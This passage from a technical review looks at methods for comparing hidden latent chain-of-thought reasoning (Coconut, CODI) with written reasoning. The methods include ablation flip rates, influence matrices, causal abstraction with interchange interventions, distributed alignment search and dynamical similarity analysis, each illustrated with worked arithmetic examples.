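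The collapse with zeros doesn't show that the content matters in Switch, since the chess model collapsed too. The loss from random vectors is better evidence, although it could also have occurred because the vectors were unfamiliar. Swapping latent thoughts between problems with equal subtotals and between problems with different ones, as in the CODI experiment, would distinguish these explanations. This would be harder in chess, where no one has specified which intermediate values a latent thought should contain.

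## Comparing cause and effect across the whole process

Swapping one latent thought can show that the answer depends on a value, but not how that value reaches the answer. In the three-step solution to the recruitment problem, for example, the 8 goes into both the multiplication and the final sum. To compare hidden and written reasoning as whole processes, researchers need to know which steps affect which others, and by what rule.

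*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* maps these effects without assuming what any step computes. It covers Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3, all with six latent thoughts.

### Which latent thoughts matter

The team replaced one latent thought with zeros, had the model recompute the later ones, and measured the flip rate, the share of final answers that changed. On GSM8K, several models had flip rates of 10% to 20% or more at some positions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the rates mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut generally had higher rates than CODI, and larger base models had lower ones. The rates also varied by position and in several cases peaked in the middle of the sequence.

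Because zeros are an unusual input, the team tried five other replacements, including averages and added noise, on the Llama version of CODI. The same positions remained the most sensitive, but milder replacements changed fewer answers, so the ranking of positions is more reliable than the percentages.

The team also stopped latent mode after each thought and recorded when the model first gave the right answer. On CommonsenseQA, most of the problems that a model ever solved were solved within the first few thoughts, while on GSM8K the number solved often kept growing until the sixth. But this number can't fall, because a problem still counts as solved if the model later switches to a wrong answer. Six independent random guesses on a five-option question would include the right answer 74% of the time.

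A third experiment tested when the model commits to an answer. On yes-or-no questions where repeated runs gave both answers, the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" clearly favoured one answer from the first latent thought. A small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the latent thoughts (described in the appendix) gave odds much closer to even until the last latent thought. The team concludes that latent thoughts retain the other answer as a possibility after the output has begun to favour one. However, such a classifier also gives even odds when it can't extract the information needed to predict the answer.

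### The influence matrix

To see how a disturbance spreads, the team zeroed latent thought $t$, stopped the model after a later thought $s$, and measured how much the probabilities for the correct answer's tokens had shifted. If the correct answer has tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the influence of $t$ at $s$ is

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\Big(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell})\;\Big\|\;p^{(s)}_{\text{disturbed}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell})\Big)\right]$$

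The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over problems. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Six steps give 15 pairs in which $t$ comes before $s$.

For comparison, the team trained the same base models to write out their reasoning, divided the text into at most six steps, and represented each step by the last-layer hidden state at its final token. They summarised each matrix by its locality, the share of all influence that falls between neighbouring steps. If influence were spread evenly over the 15 pairs of steps, locality would be 5/15, or 0.33.

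On GSM8K, written reasoning had a locality of at least 0.6 on every base model, meaning that each step mainly affected the next. Hidden reasoning had much lower locality, and more of its influence was on the last two steps. In Coconut, the strongest links often ran from early thoughts straight to the final one. CODI's links varied more between base models. The study interprets the long links as skip connections, which bypass the steps in between.

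The length of the solutions may explain part of this difference. Most GSM8K solutions have two to four steps. A three-step solution has only three pairs of steps, two of which are neighbours, so an even spread of influence would give a locality of 0.67. How much this raises the written score depends on whether the averages count missing steps as zeros, which is unclear from the published formula.

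### Long links in a perfect chain

This matrix can show a strong link between non-adjacent thoughts even when each thought directly affects only the next one. Suppose a hidden reasoner computes 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 + 1 = 17, and uses only the latest result each time. Zeroing the first thought ruins the second and therefore the third, so the answer read after the third thought changes a lot. If the model is stopped after the second thought, its answer may be only a vague guess that hardly changes when the first thought is zeroed. The matrix would then show a weak link from thought 1 to thought 2 and a strong one from thought 1 to thought 3.

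The matrix measures total influence across all paths. To isolate the influence that bypasses thought 2, researchers would have to disturb thought 1 and restore thought 2 to its normal value. In the chain, the answer would return to 17. If the answer stayed wrong, thought 1 must have influenced it by another path.

This problem also applies to written reasoning, but the written matrices still look like chains. One reason may be that the team's disturbance affects text differently.

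### Disturbing a vector while the words stay

In Coconut, the last-layer hidden state is the next input, so zeroing it removes everything the latent thought would have passed on. In written reasoning, the last layer's output at a token only helps choose the next token. Later positions can't attend to it, because attention reads only the states that enter each layer. If the written words stay the same, zeroing this output has no effect on any later step.

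The matrices for written reasoning aren't all zero, so the disturbance must have reached later steps. The team may have changed the state entering the last layer, or the model may have written different words afterwards. It is unclear from the published description which happened.

If the text stayed in place, even a disturbance that reaches later steps would be mild. A model that has written "8 × 2 = 16" has several tokens for this step and can still read the others after one vector is damaged, whereas the hidden reasoner has no such text. In the model that writes its steps, the damage might affect the next few words and then fade, which would look like a chain.

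A fairer comparison would alter a complete step in both modes. For written reasoning, researchers could change the 16 to 30, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. For hidden reasoning, they could swap in latent thoughts that encode 30 and let the model compute the rest. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that latent thoughts differ in importance, but weak evidence that hidden steps depend on one another differently than written steps do.

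### Causal abstraction

Changing the 16 to 30 is also more informative than zeroing it, because arithmetic then predicts a particular answer. Causal abstraction extends this idea to a complete algorithm. Its central requirement, set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), is that the network and the algorithm have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning that they respond in the same way when someone changes their internal variables.

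The basic test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base problem, but replace one internal variable with the value it takes in a source problem. They make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, score the match by interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

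$$\mathrm{IIA} = \text{share of pairs } (b, s) \text{ for which } \;\mathrm{network}_{v \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathrm{algorithm}_{v \leftarrow s}(b)$$

Here $b$ is the base problem, $s$ is the source problem, and $v \leftarrow s$ means that variable $v$ takes its value from the source.

For the recruitment problem, with $x$ founders, $y$ early recruits and $z$ recruits per member, the two routes are

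$$\text{Three-step: } m = x + y, \quad r = mz, \quad \text{total} = m + r$$

$$\text{Two-step: } m = x + y, \quad k = 1 + z, \quad \text{total} = mk$$

The base is the original problem, in which $m = 8$, $r = 16$, $k = 3$ and the total is 24. As a source, take a team with 4 founders, 6 early recruits and 3 recruits per member. Its values are $m = 10$, $r = 30$, $k = 4$ and a total of 40. The routes predict these answers to the base problem after each swap:

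| Swap | Three-step route | Two-step route |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ becomes 10 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| $r$ becomes 30 | 8 + 30 = 38 | 24 ($r$ plays no part) |
| $m$ becomes 10 while $r$ stays at 16 | 10 + 16 = 26 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| $k$ becomes 4 | 24 ($k$ plays no part) | 8 × 4 = 32 |

Swapping $m$ alone can't distinguish the routes, but the other three swaps can. The third also tests whether the 8 is used twice, which a single-step swap would miss. None of the predictions is 40, the source problem's answer, so researchers would notice if a swapped state simply carried that finished answer.

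A hidden and a written reasoner can be shown to do the same computation in this sense only if one algorithm predicts both. Researchers would give each reasoner the same base and source problems and make the same swaps. The vectors don't have to match, nor do the positions where the values occur. If both reasoners answer 38 when $r$ becomes 30 and 26 when only $m$ changes, they share the three-step route. If the written reasoner does this but the hidden one answers 32 when $k$ becomes 4, the hidden one uses the shorter route.

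The comparison also depends on whether the counterpart to hidden reasoning is the written text or the hidden states behind it. Replacing "16" with "30" in the text tests whether the model follows its written steps, while replacing the hidden states tests the computation that produced the text.

Two high scores also don't guarantee that the reasoners agree with each other. If each matches the algorithm on 80% of swaps, there could be as few as 60% on which both match it. Researchers should therefore compare the two reasoners' answers on each swap, including those where neither matches the algorithm.

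Researchers made this kind of swap in the earlier experiment that led CODI to answer 28, but only for one variable and only in hidden mode. No published study appears to have run the same full set of swaps on both a hidden reasoner and its written counterpart.

### Finding where a network stores a variable

An interchange intervention needs a location for each variable, but networks often spread a variable over many entries of a hidden state. Geiger and colleagues show the problem with a tiny network that should answer "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden state is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers "yes" if the two entries of that state add up to more than 1.8.

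For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94), which adds up to 0.60, so the answer is "no". For (1, 1), it is (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer is "yes". Suppose we try to change the first input from 0 to 1 inside the network by copying the first entry of the second state into the first state. This gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the network still answers "no", although the algorithm predicts "yes".

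The swap failed because each entry mixes both inputs. If we first rotate both states back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first entry now gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which produces the predicted "yes".

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. Researchers choose a layer, a token position and a number of coordinates for each variable. They train only the rotation, so that swapping those coordinates produces the answers the algorithm predicts. The swap works as in Grant's stitching method, except that both states come from the same network and share one rotation.

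Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both fail to match. An algorithm that first checks each pair separately had an IIA of 1.00 at the first of the network's three layers. One that only stores the first object and does everything else in the last step had 0.52, which is about chance. When the team searched over groups of individual neurons instead of rotations, the first algorithm reached only 0.60. They measured these scores on the swaps used to train the rotation, so the scores don't by themselves show that the alignments work on new swaps.

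The team also checked whether a variable was made up of simpler ones. In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the search seemed to find a variable for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". A second rotation split it almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the model had stored the words rather than their relation. The same test did not split the matching variable in the network that compares pairs.

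A subtotal needs this check too. A latent thought could store the 3 founders and 5 early recruits side by side instead of their sum. Swapping in a state that holds 4 and 6 would lead to an answer of 30, the same as swapping in a state that holds their sum, 10. But if researchers can change only the 3 to a 4 by editing a smaller set of coordinates, and the answer becomes 27, the model was still storing the separate numbers.

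### When every algorithm fits

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. Their theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs always give different hidden states;
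- every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order;
- the network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can then compute $r$ itself. Because each hidden state belongs to only one question, the map can identify the question, calculate that $r = 16$, and put this number in a separate coordinate. When researchers replace the 16 with 30, the map must turn the result back into a hidden state. It can output any state that makes the network answer 38, so the network passes the test even if it never computed $r$.

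This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". When they used a flexible invertible network as the map, a simple algorithm for this task had an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the network that compares pairs of objects, rotations matched the right algorithm well at the first layer and poorly at the third, but flexible maps matched it almost perfectly at all three.

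The obvious fix is to allow only rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored nearly 100% from the start. Rotations are therefore more informative, but they can still mislead. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotations had learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues found that rotations could also manipulate a random network once its hidden layer was far larger than its input. A problem with three numbers is tiny compared with the 768 entries of a GPT-2 state, so the search for a rotation needs the same control models as stitching.

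If the map is restricted to rotations, however, the search will miss 16 when a hidden reasoner stores it in a form that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues see no general solution and recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the model stores the variable linearly. For Coconut and CODI, the logit lens provides some evidence of linear storage, since it is a linear readout and often finds subtotals.

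New test cases also help, but the names or numbers in them must be new too. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names but failed when the names had not occurred in training. For arithmetic, the test should include subtotals that were not used in the search, as with the maps used for stitching.

### When several algorithms fit

Even with a restricted map, more than one algorithm can fit the same network. In a 32-neuron version of Geiger and colleagues' network, an algorithm that checks both pairs separately and one that checks only the first pair separately each had an IIA of 0.99. Both can be correct, because the second is a coarser description of the first. But the two routes through the recruitment problem are incompatible, and both would still score 100% if researchers swapped only $m$.

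Researchers should choose swaps on which the rival algorithms disagree and report every rival's score. If a hidden reasoner has an IIA of 85% for the three-step route and 84% for the two-step route, the scores are weak evidence that it follows the three-step route instead of the two-step one. Researchers should also report separate scores for the swaps that distinguish the routes, because a large number of swaps on which the routes agree would raise both scores.

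The choice of test problems can also hide a difference. Suppose each member recruits 2 people in every problem. An algorithm that triples the team size would predict every answer correctly, even after a swap of $m$. But if each of the 8 members recruits 4 people, the algorithm predicts 24 instead of the correct 40. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises this objection to the formal definitions, under which an abstraction can be valid on the inputs considered but predict wrongly on a wider range.

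None of this guarantees that only one description fits the hidden process. Researchers can rule out only the alternatives they have thought of, and a hidden reasoner may use a different route, as Coconut seems to have done in the problem about crabs. That may be acceptable for monitoring. If the three-step route correctly predicts the effect of every relevant swap on the answer, the written steps are a useful guide to the hidden process, even if another description fits equally well.

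### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid the list of candidates. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so each variant should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they are no closer, the two networks probably share an algorithm. The resulting score, congruity, runs from 0, when a network is always closer to its own variants, to 1, when it is no closer to them than to the other network.

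The congruity score was tested on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-built algorithms sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. With 100 variants of each, average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. So the score could separate broad families of algorithms and also reflect partial similarity.

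For a hidden and a written reasoner, the method would show how much two states can differ without changing the computation, which an ordinary CKA score can't. It would first need a way to find the unimportant parts of each reasoner. On ProsQA, these might include all of Coconut's latent thoughts, and variants with different latent vectors could look very different from one another. Sun and Toneva also measure closeness by how well a linear map turns one network's states into the other's, so training that rewards similar states, as CODI's does, could raise the score.

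### Comparing how states evolve

Another approach compares the rules by which states change, rather than variables or algorithms. In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) for recurrent networks, which update the same set of units repeatedly. They argue that two networks can follow equivalent rules even if their states are arranged differently.

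The method records a series of states from each system and combines them into longer vectors, for example by stacking several successive states. It then fits a matrix $A$ that predicts each vector from the one before. The distance between systems $X$ and $Y$ is

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q}\,\|A_X - Q A_Y Q^{-1}\|_F$$

where $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections.

In the earlier four-problem example, the written reasoner's step keeps the surface feature and reverses the sign of the subtotal, so its matrix has 1 and −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Hidden reasoner B, which stores the same information at different sizes, has the same matrix and a distance of 0. Reasoner A, which has no subtotal, has 1 and 0 on the diagonal and a distance of 1. DSA therefore ranks B closer than A to the written reasoner, which CKA failed to do. But reasoner C, which reverses the surface feature by mistake,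 also has a distance of 0, because exchanging its two coordinates turns its matrix into the written one. DSA misses this error because it doesn't check that the matched states belong to the same problem.

It can also separate systems that follow the same rule. Suppose a reasoner stores a running total and a number to add, and each step adds the number to the total. If another reasoner does the same but stores the total at ten times the size, the matrices are

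$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotations don't change the overall size of a matrix. The first matrix has size 1.73 and the second has size 10.10, so the distance is at least 8.37. Rescaling the states beforehand would fix this case, but not the more general one that Godara and colleagues describe, in which a curved translation relates the two systems. In their tests, DSA failed to recognise systems that were equivalent by construction. Their own method, described earlier, did recognise them, though it had the right translation among its candidates.

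### Are six latent thoughts enough?

Six latent thoughts give only five transitions per problem. Pooling the GSM8K test set gives 6,595 transitions, which is enough in principle to fit the 768 numbers in each row of GPT-2's matrix. Stacking several states into each vector adds numbers to fit and leaves fewer transitions. With three states per vector, each row has 2,304 numbers and there are 3,957 transitions. With five, each row has 3,840 numbers and there are only 1,319 transitions. Researchers could add problems from the training set, but each series would still be only six thoughts long.

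The length matters because DSA assumes that one rule applies at every step. On GPT-2, however, CODI may alternate between computing values and storing them. Five transitions would then include at most three of one kind and two of the other, and a single matrix would combine both kinds.

The next latent thought also depends on the question. In the recruitment problem, a team of 8 brings in 16 new recruits if each member recruits 2 people, and 24 if each recruits 3. If the latent thought holds only the 8 and the model looks up the other number in the question, no rule can predict the next thought from the current one alone. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results suggest that most of the hidden reasoners they studied leave such numbers in the question.

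*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related weakness in the original method, which ignores inputs and so can rate two similar systems as different when their inputs differ. It separates the effect of inputs from the system's own dynamics. In written reasoning, the new token at each step could be treated as an input, but the model produced that token itself. When it writes "16", the token is both the result of one step and the input to the next, so treating it as an outside influence would remove part of the computation that researchers want to compare.

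The two modes also run at different speeds. GPT-2's written solutions take about 31 tokens, so one latent thought may cover as much reasoning as several tokens. If written reasoning turned a state by 10 degrees per token and hidden reasoning turned it by 50 degrees per thought, they could follow the same path and still have different matrices. The right comparison would be between the hidden matrix and the fifth power of the written one. Recording the written states only at the end of each equation would avoid this mismatch but leave only two to four states for most problems.

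A small distance can also mean that neither system is computing much. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found that latent thoughts with little influence on the answer were often nearly the same from one step to the next. A matrix that leaves its input unchanged predicts such a series almost perfectly, so two systems whose latent thoughts barely change would appear to match closely.

DSA is better suited to looped models, which follow one fixed rule. A run of 32 repetitions gives 31 transitions. Researchers could use these to compare two looped models, or one model on easy and hard problems. To compare a looped model with written reasoning, they would still have to choose what in the written reasoning corresponds to the repetitions.
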